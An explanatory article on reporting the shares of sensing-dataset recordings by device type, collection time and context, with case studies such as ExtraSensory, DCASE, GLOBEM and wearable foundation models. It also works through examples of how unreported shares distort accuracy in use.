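# Reporting the share of data by device type, collection time and context in sensing datasets

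## What is the composition of a sensing dataset, and when is it representative?

A sensing dataset is a collection of recordings from physical sensors, such as accelerometers (which register movement), optical heart-rate sensors, microphones or medical scanners. Developers use these recordings to train and test machine-learning models that recognise walking, sleep or disease. The composition of a sensing dataset is the share of its data that comes from each device type, collection time and context. For example, nine tenths of the recordings might come from one make of watch, from summer or from a laboratory. These shares affect where a model trained on the dataset is likely to work.

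*Recognizing Detailed Human Context In-the-Wild from Smartphones and Smartwatches* (Vaizman, Ellis and Lanckriet, 2016) describes ExtraSensory, a typical sensing dataset. The researchers recruited sixty people around the San Diego campus of the University of California, nearly all of them students or research assistants. Each ran an app on their own phone for about a week. The researchers also offered everyone a smartwatch, which 56 agreed to wear. Every minute the app stored 20 seconds of movement, sound and other signals, and the participants labelled what they were doing ("sleeping", "at home", "phone in pocket"). This produced 308,320 labelled minutes.

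*EmoPhone* (2026) is a phone and wearable dataset for studying emotion, with three waves of 92, 99 and 106 participants. Some sensors are not carried or worn by participants. *Augmenting Surveys With Data From Sensors and Apps* (Struminskaya, Lugtig and colleagues, 2020) describes a Chicago study that combined a health survey of older residents with weather and air pollution readings from sensors around the city.

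Device type means the kind, make or model of the hardware that made a recording, and its software version if that affects the signal. iPhones and Android phones usually have much the same sensors, but Struminskaya and colleagues point out that the operating system affects how often a sensor takes a reading and what third-party apps may do with it. Devices can vary widely even within one operating system. Participants in the first wave of *EmoPhone* used 34 phone models on Android versions 8 to 10, and those in the third used 37 model families on versions 8 to 12.

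Collection time is the year, season, day of the week or hour of a recording. Collection methods often change over time. Between the first and third waves, the EmoPhone researchers cut the daily prompts for self-reports from 15 to 10. They also replaced periodic batch uploads, which had sometimes left gaps of several hours, with hourly uploads.

Context covers the other circumstances of collection: place, activity, the position of the device on the body, country, laboratory or daily life, and whether participants owned the device or got it from the researchers. In a bring-your-own-device study, participants record on hardware they already own. Struminskaya and colleagues cite a review of studies that ask people about their lives in the moment. Of these studies, 45% reported issuing devices, 42% used participants' own devices, and 4% combined the two. ExtraSensory also combined issued and personal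 devices, since the phones belonged to participants but the watches did not.

A group is all the recordings that share one value of an attribute, such as all those from one watch model. Describing a dataset's composition means counting the data in each group, and the first difficulty is choosing what to count.

### The unit of counting

Suppose 50 people wear a watch and record 20 hours each, while 50 others carry a phone and record 2 hours each. Watch wearers make up 50% of the participants, but they contribute 50 × 20 = 1,000 of the 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 hours, or 91%. Describing the dataset as "half watch, half phone" would be correct for participants but would mislead most readers about the data a model had learned from.

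Real datasets show the same gap, though it is smaller. In ExtraSensory, 93% of participants have some data from the watch's accelerometer, but only 68% of the labelled minutes do (210,716 of 308,320). The amount of data can also differ between participants who have the same sampling schedule. In *Using mobile phone sensor technology for mental health research* (2018), an app scheduled 9,156 samples per participant over four weeks, but the share it collected ranged from 16.3% on one device to 95.4% on another, with no clear relation to the phone's model. A count of participants gives those two phones equal weight, although one supplied roughly 1,500 samples and the other 8,700.

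A paper that reports hours of data needs to say how it counts them, because the time labelled can differ from the time recorded. The labelled minutes in ExtraSensory add up to about 5,100 hours, but each has only 20 seconds of signal, so the high-frequency recordings total about 1,700 hours.

Hours (or minutes, or samples) measure how much of the training signal comes from each group, while the number of participants shows how many different bodies and habits that signal covers. A thousand hours from five people covers a much narrower range of both than a thousand hours from fifty.

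### Separate totals and joint tables

Most dataset descriptions count one attribute at a time, so they don't show how attributes overlap. Of ExtraSensory's sixty participants, for example, 34 used iPhones and 26 used Android phones; 34 were women and 26 were men. From those totals alone, the number of women with iPhones could be anything from 8 to 34. If it were 34, every woman would have had an iPhone and every man an Android phone, and nobody could separate the effect of the phone from the effect of the person's sex.

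A joint table counts recordings by two or more attributes at once, so it shows how those attributes combine. The most useful pair for a sensing dataset is usually device and label, because it exposes confounding. Confounding is a link between the label and something else, such as the device, that lets a model score well for the wrong reason.

Joint tables grow quickly, though. The third wave of EmoPhone has 106 participants and 37 model families, an average of fewer than three people per family. Crossing those families with the four seasons would give 148 cells, more than the number of participants. The only ways to avoid this are to choose which attributes to cross or to merge models into broader categories.

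### Training data and test data

A dataset also has parts, each with its own composition. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) compares training data, from which a model learns, to a student's study guide. Validation data serve as practice tests while developers adjust the model. Because those adjustments fit the model to the validation data, developers need separate test data to measure how the finished model performs.

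The training and test sets can each have different shares from the dataset as a whole. A dataset that is half watch data and half phone data could, in principle, have all the watch data in the training set and all the phone data in the test set. Training shares affect what the model learns, while test shares determine how much each group counts in the average score. A per-group result, meaning a performance figure for one group alone, avoids this weighting, but it is steady only if the test set includes enough data from that group. In ExtraSensory's evaluation, each round trained on 48 users and tested on the other 12. Twelve people drawn at random from the sixty would include about five Android owners, too few to include all seven brands of Android phone in the dataset.

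### What "representative" can mean

Representativeness is how well a dataset matches or covers a stated target population, that is, the people, devices, times and settings in which someone means to use a model. Without a named target the word has no content. People use it anyway. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued its uses in a series of papers that began in 1979, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list the six that they found:

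- bare praise for the data, with no argument behind it;
- the absence of selective forces, so that nothing favoured some cases over others;
- a miniature of the population;
- a typical or ideal case;
- coverage of the population's variety;
- a loose term that the writer pins down later by describing the sampling method.

All six meanings were still in use four decades later. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. They found the coverage sense in 61% and the miniature sense in 14%. Ten papers used the word only as unsupported praise. Three meanings matter most for sensing data: the miniature, coverage, and a sample with known probabilities of selection.

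The oldest meaning of "representative" in official statistics is a miniature of the population. Anders Kiaer, the first director of Norway's statistical office, proposed in 1895 that surveying a carefully chosen part of a country could replace a full count. Bethlehem (2009) recounts in *The rise of survey sampling* that Kiaer picked 13 of Norway's 61 cities and 109 of its 498 municipalities, using census figures to give each main industry its correct weight. The average of the sample then served as the estimate for the country. By this standard, if 10% of a model's future users wear watches, then 10% of the dataset should come from watches, in whatever unit the researchers have chosen. The drawback is that a group that makes up 1% of users supplies only 1% of the data, which may be too little to learn from or to test on.

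Coverage instead means that every relevant group is present in sufficient number, whatever its share of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measuring it by entropy, C = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of group i. The value is highest when all groups are the same size. For the watches and phones above, it is 0.69 by participants, the maximum for two groups, but 0.30 by hours, so the unit of counting matters here too. Entropy is also calculated only over the listed groups, so a watch model missing from the list does not lower the score.

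In the remaining meaning, "representative" describes how researchers drew the sample. Suppose a target population has 1,000 watch wearers and 9,000 people who carry only a phone, and researchers draw 50 from each group at random. A watch wearer had a 1 in 20 chance of selection and a phone carrier 1 in 180. Counting each watch wearer 20 times and each phone carrier 180 times restores the true shares of 10% and 90%. This method, called reweighting, counts some recordings more than others so that group shares match those of the target population. The sample is not a miniature of the population, but it supports sound estimates. Jerzy Neyman developed much of the theory in 1934, and Bethlehem credits Horvitz and Thompson with completing it in 1952, when they showed that a useful estimate is always possible as long as the selection probabilities are known and positive. Chasalow and Levy (2021),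 in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, observe that Neyman in effect moved the word "representative" from the sample to the method. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) extends the idea to choosing the training set itself.

Researchers rarely know what chance each person had of joining a sensing study. The ExtraSensory study, for example, recruited participants through fliers and campus email lists, so those chances are unknown. Researchers can still reweight such data to match known population totals, but they must then assume that the people who joined resemble people in the same group who did not.

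### Which meaning suits which purpose

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared miniature and coverage samples using United States census data. They trained linear models to predict the logarithm of people's income in California, using samples of 31,306 people. One kind of sample was a miniature by age, sex and race. Another, the coverage sample, favoured people with unusual characteristics, so it was spread more evenly over the range of possible cases. The model trained on the miniature did better on other Californians, with a mean squared error of 0.79 against 0.83, and nearly matched a model trained on five times as much data. When they applied the same models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the model trained on the coverage sample did better in 41 of the 50, with an average improvement of 4%. Its predictions also differed less between White and Native American people, who make up 62.2%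 and 0.9% of the California data.

These results come from income records and simple models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to accelerometers. According to the paper, the coverage method also helps a small group only where its members look different from the majority in the data. Still, the direction of the effect makes sense for sensing. A miniature of the population suits someone who wants the best average performance, or an accurate estimate of it, in a population that will stay as it is. Coverage suits someone who needs per-group results or expects the mix of devices and settings to change. Sampling with known probabilities suits a claim about a whole population with a stated margin of error, such as how many hours adults in a country sleep.

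A project may need more than one of these, such as coverage in the training data and a miniature in the test data. Aviation offers a precedent for treating them as separate requirements. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the European aviation safety agency EASA expects applicants to address both the completeness and the representativeness of their data, where representativeness means agreement with a distribution fixed in advance.

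None of the three necessarily holds when the target population changes. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin-cancer detection, points out that a perfect sample of one population guarantees nothing about a model's performance in another. The target population can also change simply because time passes. The iPhones in ExtraSensory range from the iPhone 4 to the iPhone 6, so even a sample that perfectly matched the phones on that campus would have stopped matching them within a few years. Chasalow and Levy note that a sample cannot match a population on every attribute at once, because it would also have to match on every combination of attributes. They conclude that the word "representative" is rarely enough without further detail. For a sensing dataset, that detail must include at least a target population, a list of attributes and a unit.

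### How the concern reached mobile sensing

Survey statisticians worried mainly about whom they had asked. Researchers who collect data from phones also worry that the measuring instrument differs between participants. Blunck, Bouvin and colleagues (2013) considered both problems in *On heterogeneity in mobile sensing applications aiming at representative data collection*, published at a workshop-level venue of UbiComp, the main conference on ubiquitous computing. They traced unevenness in the data to differences in platforms, hardware, software versions and participants. Drawing on three of their own projects, in citizen science, crowd awareness and tracking people's routes, they defined terms for the causes and described how each affected the recordings.

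Scientists and policymakers had begun to draw conclusions from data from volunteers' phones, and Blunck and colleagues called on the field to establish good practice so that those conclusions would be valid. Two years later, *Smart Devices are Different* (2015), which cites their paper, compared 36 phones and watches of 13 models and found that the differences between them significantly impaired activity recognition.

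## How much does accuracy change with the device, the time and the setting?

In published tests, moving a model to devices missing from its training data lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points in one case and by less than one point in another. The loss depends on how the devices alter the signal and which parts of the signal the task needs.

### Why two devices record the same event differently

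An accelerometer's sampling rate is the number of readings it takes per second. If someone takes two steps a second, a 100 Hz sensor (100 readings a second) takes 50 readings per step, but a 32 Hz sensor takes only 16. The slower sensor also cannot capture vibrations above 16 Hz, because capturing a vibration takes at least two readings per cycle. *HeteroWear* (Mohammadpour and Shaeri, 2026) uses these two rates as its example of a research-grade sensor and a consumer smartwatch.

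The gaps between readings can also vary, which engineers call jitter. A phone that is busy with other apps may deliver some readings late. If a model assumes equal gaps, a step will then look stretched or squeezed. Sometimes the clock is wrong. Mohammadpour and Shaeri found isolated jumps of several years in the timestamps of one public dataset, and timestamps in another that did not always run forwards. In the second dataset, these errors inflated the apparent length of the recordings by orders of magnitude. Anyone who calculated that dataset's composition in hours without correcting the timestamps could have got the shares badly wrong.

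Sensors also differ in gain and bias, even within one model of phone. To a good approximation,

reading = gain × true acceleration + bias.

A phone lying still should read 9.81 m/s², the pull of gravity. With a gain of 1.02 and a bias of 0.10 it reads 10.11, and with a gain of 0.98 and a bias of −0.10 it reads 9.51. Software can cancel both errors, as Mohammadpour and Shaeri do, by subtracting the average from each stretch of signal and dividing by the standard deviation. This works because the same gain and bias apply to every reading in the stretch. But subtracting the average also removes information about how the device was tilted, and the correction doesn't help with jitter or a low sampling rate.

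Every microphone strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and a phone's software may then narrow the difference between loud and quiet passages, which is called dynamic range compression. Heittola, Mesaros and Virtanen (2020), in *Acoustic Scene Classification in DCASE 2020 Challenge*, reproduced both effects to simulate phones. They convolved a clean recording x with the impulse response h (the response to a very brief sound) of a real mobile device. This gives the recording as that device's microphone would have picked it up. They then applied compression c, with settings specific to the device, to get the simulated recording y = c(h ∗ x).

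An optical heart-rate sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which varies with the flow of blood at each heartbeat. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *PPG as a Bridge*, recorded this pulse signal with a ring, a wristband, a pair of glasses and an earphone. Its quality depended on the strength of the light, contact with the skin, stray outside light and the part of the body. Fingertips give the clearest signal, wrists give a weaker and less stable one, and the ear canal and the bridge of the nose fall in between. A clip that measures light passing through the finger also produces an upside-down version of the curve from a sensor that measures reflected light.

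Some of the difference comes later, from the device's software. Liu and colleagues also extracted the pulse from videos of the face, where faint colour changes follow the heartbeat. The Android phones they tried compressed the video, with no setting to turn this off, and the pulse signal was much worse than on an iPhone. A fitness tracker may store only a step count, which depends on the manufacturer's rule for what counts as a step.

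Where a device is worn or carried changes the movement that reaches its sensor. When someone eats soup, a watch on the wrist moves with every spoonful, while a phone in a pocket hardly moves. Because people wear watches on their wrists and carry phones in pockets or bags, a test that compares phones with watches usually measures the effects of hardware and position together.

### Phones, watches and microphones

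In *Smart Devices are Different* (2015), Allan Stisen, Henrik Blunck and colleagues compared 36 phones and watches from four manufacturers, with nine participants. They had noticed that activity recognition often worked much worse across many devices than published results suggested, so they measured the effects of differences in sensors, devices and processor workload. The loss of accuracy varied with the device and the recognition technique, so the same phone might affect one technique more than another. The hardware is now more than a decade old, but the recordings are still used as a public dataset called HHAR.

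Sound allows a cleaner test, because several devices can record the same moment side by side. In one task of DCASE, an annual sound recognition contest, a program must decide where a clip was recorded, choosing from ten kinds of place such as an airport, a park or a tram. For the 2020 contest, Heittola and colleagues prepared a dataset of recordings from European cities, made on four devices at once. Device A is a high-quality recorder, and B, C and D are consumer devices. The dataset also includes simulated devices, whose names begin with S, based on A's recordings.

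The training set contains 13,965 ten-second clips. Device A supplies 10,215 (73.1%), and devices B, C, S1, S2 and S3 supply 750 each (5.4% each). S4, S5 and S6 supply none, because the organisers kept them for testing. *Low-complexity deep learning frameworks for acoustic scene classification using teacher-student scheme* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) gives slightly lower counts for B and C (749 and 748), which leaves A's share at 73%. It also lists 750 clips each for S4 to S6, though it uses those devices only for evaluation. Including those clips in the total would put A's share at 63%.

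The organisers' example system for 2020 did not account for differences between devices. On the development data, its accuracy was 70.6% for device A, about 50% to 60% for the other devices in the training set, and 39% to 48% for devices outside it. The final evaluation covered eleven devices, five of which were not in the training set. Accuracy was 63.1% on the devices in the training set and 37.2% on the new ones, a difference of 26 percentage points.

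*Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy separately for each device. The table lists these accuracies beside each device's share of the full training set. They are not comparable with the 2020 accuracies because, by 2025, the clips lasted one second, each model had to fit into 128 kB of memory, and entrants could train on only a quarter of the DCASE training data.

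| Device | Training clips (full set) | Share of training clips | Accuracy, one model for all devices | Accuracy, model tuned to the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (real) | 10,215 | 73.1% | 62.8% | 64.0% |
| B (real) | 750 | 5.4% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| C (real) | 750 | 5.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |
| S1 (simulated) | 750 | 5.4% | 48.5% | 48.7% |
| S2 (simulated) | 750 | 5.4% | 47.3% | 48.7% |
| S3 (simulated) | 750 | 5.4% | 52.9% | 52.7% |
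| S4 (simulated) | 0 | 0% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| S5 (simulated) | 0 | 0% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| S6 (simulated) | 0 | 0% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

Device A leads by at least eight points in the single-model column. Both its share of the training data and its recording quality could explain this, since it is the best recorder of the nine and its clips might be easier to recognise whatever the model had trained on. The simulated devices give a fairer comparison because the organisers made all six in the same way. The average accuracy is 49.6% for S1 to S3, which are in the training set, and 46.0% for S4 to S6, which are not. A 5% share of the training data seems to raise accuracy by three or four points. This is a rough estimate because each group has only three devices, and S4 did better than S2.

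Average accuracy also depends on the mix of devices in the test set. The test set has the same number of clips from each of the nine devices, and the model's average accuracy is 50.7%. If the test clips had come from the devices in the same proportions as the full training set, the same model would have scored about 59.7%.

In 2025 the organisers told entrants which device had recorded each test clip, if that device was in the training set. They had withheld this information in earlier years. The example system used it to switch to a version of the model tuned to that device, which raised average accuracy from 50.7% to 51.9%. Accuracy rose most on device C, by almost five points, and fell slightly on S3. It did not improve on devices outside the training set, because the system had no recordings from them to tune on.

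### Another year or another country

For models of behaviour, accuracy may depend less on the device than on the year the data were collected. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) followed students at one American university for ten weeks in each of four years, from 2018 to 2021. The dataset covers 497 people and 705 person-years, because some people took part more than once. An app on each student's own phone recorded location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit supplied by the researchers recorded steps and sleep. The researchers tested how well 18 algorithms could detect from these signals whether a student had reported at least mild symptoms of depression.

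They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on people with symptoms and its accuracy on people without them. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the algorithm that did best within a single year, which selects features using association rules, and *Reorder*, the researchers' own, which did best overall across years.

| Test | Best single-year algorithm | *Reorder* |
|---|---|---|
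| Same people, later in the same year | 0.691 | 0.626 |
| Same people, a different year | 0.494 | 0.573 |
| A whole year left out of training | 0.502 | 0.547 |
| Training before the pandemic, testing after it began, and the reverse | 0.519 | 0.525 |

The best single-year algorithm did no better than guessing in a year it was not trained on. In the first and third rows, however, the people change along with the year. Within a single year, the model trains on the first 80% of each person's data and tests on the rest, so its training data includes everyone in the test. The second row includes only students who took part in more than one year. The best single-year algorithm still did no better than guessing there, so a change of year alone can be enough to ruin a model's accuracy on this task. *Reorder* kept some of its advantage.

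The loss in accuracy might be smaller between two ordinary years. Data collection for 2020 began just after the national lockdown, and daily steps in 2020 and 2021 were nearly 50% lower than in the two earlier years. Every round took place in spring, so seasonal changes in activity don't explain the loss.

Xu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to identify the year from one day's behaviour. It was right 62.3% of the time with training data from a single user and 91.1% with data from 100 users. Rescaling each person's data to their own usual range reduced the differences between years but did not remove them.

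Some of those differences may come from changes in the devices or labels rather than in behaviour. According to *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), the students wore two Fitbit models, the Flex 2 and the Inspire 2. If the researchers changed models between rounds, part of the apparent effect of the year comes from the tracker. In the public release of the data, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that the first year lacked the weekly depression questionnaire, so they created that year's labels by applying a simple rule to answers from another questionnaire. In the second year, the rule agreed with the real labels about three quarters of the time.

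Accuracy also varies by country. For *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (2022), Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues ran the same phone study with 678 college students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the United Kingdom. The students reported their mood 329,974 times, and the researchers used models to infer it from activity, location, app use and other phone signals. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing again scores 0.5.

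Models trained and tested within one country scored between 0.76 and 0.98 when the training data included some earlier data from the test users (partial personalisation). With the same partial personalisation, models averaged 0.66 to 0.73 in a country missing from the original training data. Without any data from the test users, the averages in a new country fell to between 0.46 and 0.55. These last figures reflect both a new country and new users, so they overstate the effect of the country alone.

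Adding countries to the training data helped some places more than others. A single model trained on all eight countries, also with partial personalisation, reached 0.81, which was better than a model trained only on the Asian countries but worse than one trained only on the European ones. Meegahapola and colleagues suggest that daily routines in Denmark, Italy and the United Kingdom may resemble each other more than those in China, India and Mongolia. They also found that negative moods became more common from morning to night in every country. A dataset with mostly evening reports would therefore contain more negative labels than one with mostly morning reports, even from the same people.

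Laboratory and everyday recordings can differ in a similar way. In *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data*, Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues (2026) compared skin conductance, a common measure of stress that rises with sweating, across 29 datasets. Datasets from experiments designed to provoke stress or emotion contained more high readings, while datasets on stress in everyday life contained more readings close to zero, presumably because strong arousal is rare on an ordinary day. The researchers did not measure how much this difference in the signal affects accuracy.

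### Do newer models make the shares irrelevant?

In the DCASE contest, better methods cut the accuracy lost on new devices from 26 points to 3.5. The winning entry in 2020 used the same training set as the example system, with 73% of the data from device A, and scored 78.1% on familiar devices and 74.6% on new ones. This gives some support to the view that the mix of devices in the training data no longer matters much, because current models can cope with devices they have never seen. The most common of the better methods was data augmentation, in which developers alter the training clips, for example by blending them or changing their frequencies, so that the model trains on more varied sound than the recordings contain.

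The loss still ranged from 2.4 to 8.3 points among the best entries from the ten leading teams, and every system did best on device A. Most of those entries combined several models, which takes more memory and computing power than a small device may have. The 2025 example system, which had to be small, included a technique meant to reduce differences between devices, but its accuracy still differed by 20 points between devices A and S6.

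Four studies from 2026 tested newer models on other kinds of sensor. HeteroWear, published in November, is the most direct test for movement. Mohammadpour and Shaeri pretrained a model on recordings from several public datasets, without using the activity labels, and trained an identical model from scratch for comparison. They then fitted both to labelled data from some devices and tested them on others, using two datasets, HHAR and WISDM. WISDM contains 18 activities recorded by a phone and a watch at the same time. The scores are macro-F1, which penalises both missed and false detections and weights every activity equally. A perfect score is 1.

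| Dataset and test | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| WISDM, familiar devices, new people | 0.676 | 0.704 |
| WISDM, trained on phones, tested on watches | 0.491 | 0.556 |
| WISDM, trained on watches, tested on phones | 0.538 | 0.591 |
| HHAR, familiar devices, new people | 0.741 | 0.823 |
| HHAR, first held-out device model | 0.676 | 0.755 |
| HHAR, second held-out device model | 0.703 | 0.771 |

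Pretraining improved every score, but models still scored lower on unfamiliar devices. On HHAR, the pretrained model lost 0.05 to 0.07 on an unfamiliar device, and the model trained from scratch lost 0.04 to 0.07. On WISDM, pretraining reduced the drop, but it was still between 0.11 and 0.15. Part of that drop is due to body position and part to the loss of a sensor, since the tests on familiar devices used the phone and the watch together. The comparison between rows is rough because the tests divide the data differently.

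The true penalty could be larger. Mohammadpour and Shaeri kept the target dataset out of pretraining, but other datasets in the collection contain similar phones and watches, so the held-out devices were not entirely new. They ran each experiment only once, and HHAR has nine people.

The best evidence that accuracy changes little with the device comes from Liu and colleagues, who in February described a way to unlock wearables with a phone. The phone films the user's face during unlocking and extracts the pulse, and a program checks whether it matches the pulse from the wearable. In tests with 33 seated people, balanced accuracy was 95.5%. When the researchers removed each wearable from the training data in turn, the largest drop was for the earphone, from 96.2% to 95.6%.

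The loss may be small because the program compares two recordings of one heart at one moment, which depends more on the timing of the beats than on the exact shape of the curve. It may also help that the researchers first filter every signal to the range of normal resting heart rates, convert it to a common sampling rate and choose the best channel.

The test was also easier than it looks because the researchers built the same optical sensor and electronics into the ring, the band and the glasses. Leaving one of them out therefore tested a new body position more than new hardware. The earphone, a commercial product, was the only wearable with different electronics, and it had the largest drop.

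The accuracy figures also leave out recordings the system could not use, because the software discards segments with heavy interference. In a second study, with 10 people, the setting had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on how often the system could produce a result. At a normal distance, 85.8% of the signals from the phone's camera passed the quality check, and accuracy was 96.9%. When participants held the phone at arm's length and moved their heads, only 66.8% passed, and accuracy was 96.2%.

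Liu and colleagues' results for posture show why more balanced training data would not always help. Accuracy fell from 95.5% when people sat to 92.9% when they stood, apparently because standing weakens the pulse signal at every measurement site. A model trained only on sitting people scored 92.3% on standing people, so leaving out standing recordings lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Collecting more standing data could recover those 0.6 points, but not the 2.6 points lost to the weaker signal.

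Two other models appear to transfer well, but neither test isolates the effect of the device. *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* (Wu, Zhu and Xu, 2026) presents StepFM, a model released in July that predicts diseases from step counts. Wu, Zhu and Xu pretrained it on 141 million minutes of data from wrist-worn ActiGraph monitors in an American health survey. They then tested it on an earlier round of the survey, in which people wore ActiGraphs at the waist, and on a Fitbit study in Switzerland and a ScanWatch study in the United Kingdom. StepFM had a higher average AUROC than the rival models on all three datasets.

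StepFM outperforms its closest rival, NormWear, with both wrist and waist monitors, but both models score about 0.05 lower with waist monitors. Across the 19 diseases that appear in both rounds of the American survey, StepFM's average falls from 0.735 with wrist monitors to 0.684 with waist monitors, and NormWear's falls from 0.711 to 0.664. Wu and colleagues treat this comparison as a controlled test of the move from wrist to waist, but the two rounds took place about six years apart and involved different people.

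The other two studies differ in even more ways at once. The average was 0.777 with Fitbits, higher than with the wrist monitors, but the Swiss study concerned disability and fatigue in multiple sclerosis, which are different prediction problems. Without results from a second device on the same people, nobody can say how much the change of device affected accuracy.

UME, the skin-conductance model that Alchieri and colleagues first described in March, has the same limitation. They pretrained it on 20,674 hours of recordings from 436 people, all made with the Empatica E4 wristband. They used a single device so that the model would learn about the body and not about differences between sensors. They then tested it on six other E4 datasets and on three datasets from two Shimmer devices. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.89 on the E4 and from 0.60 to 0.75 on the Shimmers.

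Alchieri and colleagues conclude that the model generalises to the two new devices, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the device from that of the dataset. The task, the participants and the data collection method changed too. A harder task on the E4 could hide a loss of accuracy on the Shimmer, and an easier one could make the loss look larger than it is.

For both StepFM and UME, the researchers also fitted a final classification layer to labelled recordings from each new dataset, so the new device was missing from the pretraining data but present in the last stage of training. The results suggest that a developer with some labelled data from a new device can reuse an existing model, but they do not show that the model would work on a device from which the developer has no data.

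### Which tasks are sensitive to the device

The device most clearly affects accuracy in recognising places from sound and activities from movement. Both tasks rely on details of the signal, such as the balance of frequencies in a street or the motion of a hand, and these details change with the microphone, sampling rate or body position. Matching two pulse signals is the clearest example of a task that hardly depends on the device, because heartbeats keep the same rhythm throughout the body and a distorted signal is good enough as long as the beats remain visible.

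Predictions from step counts probably fall between these two. The hardware matters much less when a tracker reduces movement to one number a minute, but where it is worn and how it counts steps still matter. The evidence does not yet allow a judgement about skin conductance. Models of mood and depression clearly become less accurate when the year or country changes, but the effect of the phone or tracker is unknown.

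Researchers could run the tests on unfamiliar devices only because they knew which device had made each recording. Such labels can also improve the model. When Mohammadpour and Shaeri removed the information about sensor type, body position, device and sampling rate from their model, its score on HHAR fell from 0.823 to 0.781. They removed all four at once, so it is unclear how much the device label contributed.

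Alchieri and colleagues publish the hours, number of people, device and setting for each of their 29 datasets, so readers can work out the composition. The Shimmer devices account for 98 of the 22,791 hours, or 0.4%. Laboratory recordings make up about 1% of the hours but come from 31% of the people. The GLOBEM release includes a file with each student's phone platform, iOS or Android, but lists no file for the Fitbit model. If a model fails in a new year, readers cannot use those files to check whether a change of tracker contributed.

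## How do unreported proportions turn into errors in use?

A model's overall accuracy on a test set is the average of its accuracy on each group, weighted by the group's share of the test recordings:

overall accuracy = Σ sᵢ × aᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of group i and aᵢ is the model's accuracy on that group. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) gives the same equation for errors. The shares usually change when people start to use the model, and overall accuracy changes with them even if accuracy on every group stays the same.

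Suppose a test set has 1,000 clips, 900 from device A and 100 from device B. The model gets 828 of A's clips right (92%) and 70 of B's (70%), so its overall accuracy is 89.8%. But in use, 40% of recordings come from A and 60% from B, so accuracy falls to 0.4 × 92% + 0.6 × 70% = 78.8%. The error rate is 21.2%, more than twice the 10.2% implied by the published score, although the model's accuracy on each device hasn't changed.

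With two devices, the drop equals the change in share multiplied by the difference in accuracy, here 0.5 × 22 = 11 points. There would be no drop if the model were equally accurate on both devices, or if the test had the same device mix as everyday use.

The equation works for any measure that averages over individual recordings, such as accuracy or mean squared error, but Rolf and colleagues point out that it does not work for AUROC. AUROC compares positive and negative cases that may come from different devices, so the shares and the AUROC for each device are not enough to calculate the overall AUROC.

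### What a reader can work out from each kind of report

Suppose three readers want to predict a product's accuracy in use before it goes on sale. They all know that the mix will be 40% A and 60% B, but they have different information about the test.

One reader has only the overall score of 89.8%. Every test clip might have come from A, in which case the model could get everything or nothing right on B. Given the mix of A and B in use, accuracy in use could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. Without knowing that mix, the reader could not set any limits on accuracy in use.

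Another reader also knows that the test set was 90% A and 10% B. This gives one equation, 0.9a + 0.1b = 89.8, where the accuracies on A and B, a and b, are both unknown. If the model failed on every clip from B, it scored 99.8% on A, and its accuracy in use would be 39.9%. If it was perfect on B, it scored 88.7% on A, and its accuracy in use would be 95.5%. The reader can therefore place accuracy in use only between about 40% and 95%, which is hardly better than having no shares.

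Statisticians call this calculation the method of bounds and trace it to a 1953 paper by Duncan and Davis. In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) show that nobody can narrow such bounds without further information, and note that the bounds are often wide. Their method assumes the direction of a difference but not its size. For example, a reader might be confident that B, with its cheaper microphone, is no easier for the model than A. Neither accuracy on B nor accuracy in use can then exceed 89.8%. An assumption of this general kind made the range about 67% narrower when Elzayn and colleagues used county totals to estimate the difference in vaccination rates between Republicans and Democrats.

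A second test set with a different mix would help more. If the same model scored 81% on a set that was half A and half B, the reader could solve two equations to get the accuracy on each device, 92% and 70%. This works only if accuracy on each device is the same in both test sets, which might not be true if one set was recorded in a noisier place.

The last reader has the results for each device, 92% and 70%, and can use them to calculate 78.8% without the test shares, assuming those results carry over to everyday use. The reader still needs to know how many recordings each result is based on.

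### Why the counts still matter

B's 70% comes from 100 clips, so its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about plus or minus 9 points. A has 900 clips and a margin under 2 points. B makes up most of the recordings in use, so most of the uncertainty in the estimate of 78.8% plus or minus 5.4 points comes from B. The published score of 89.8% has a margin of about 2 points across the whole test set, which makes it look much more certain than any forecast based on it can be.

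These margins assume that the clips are independent, but clips from one person tend to resemble each other. Suppose B's 100 clips came from five people, 20 from each, and the correlation between results from the same person was 0.2. The usual correction divides the number of clips by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8, which leaves the equivalent of 21 independent clips. The margin for B then grows to about 20 points. A report therefore needs the number of people in each group as well as the number of recordings.

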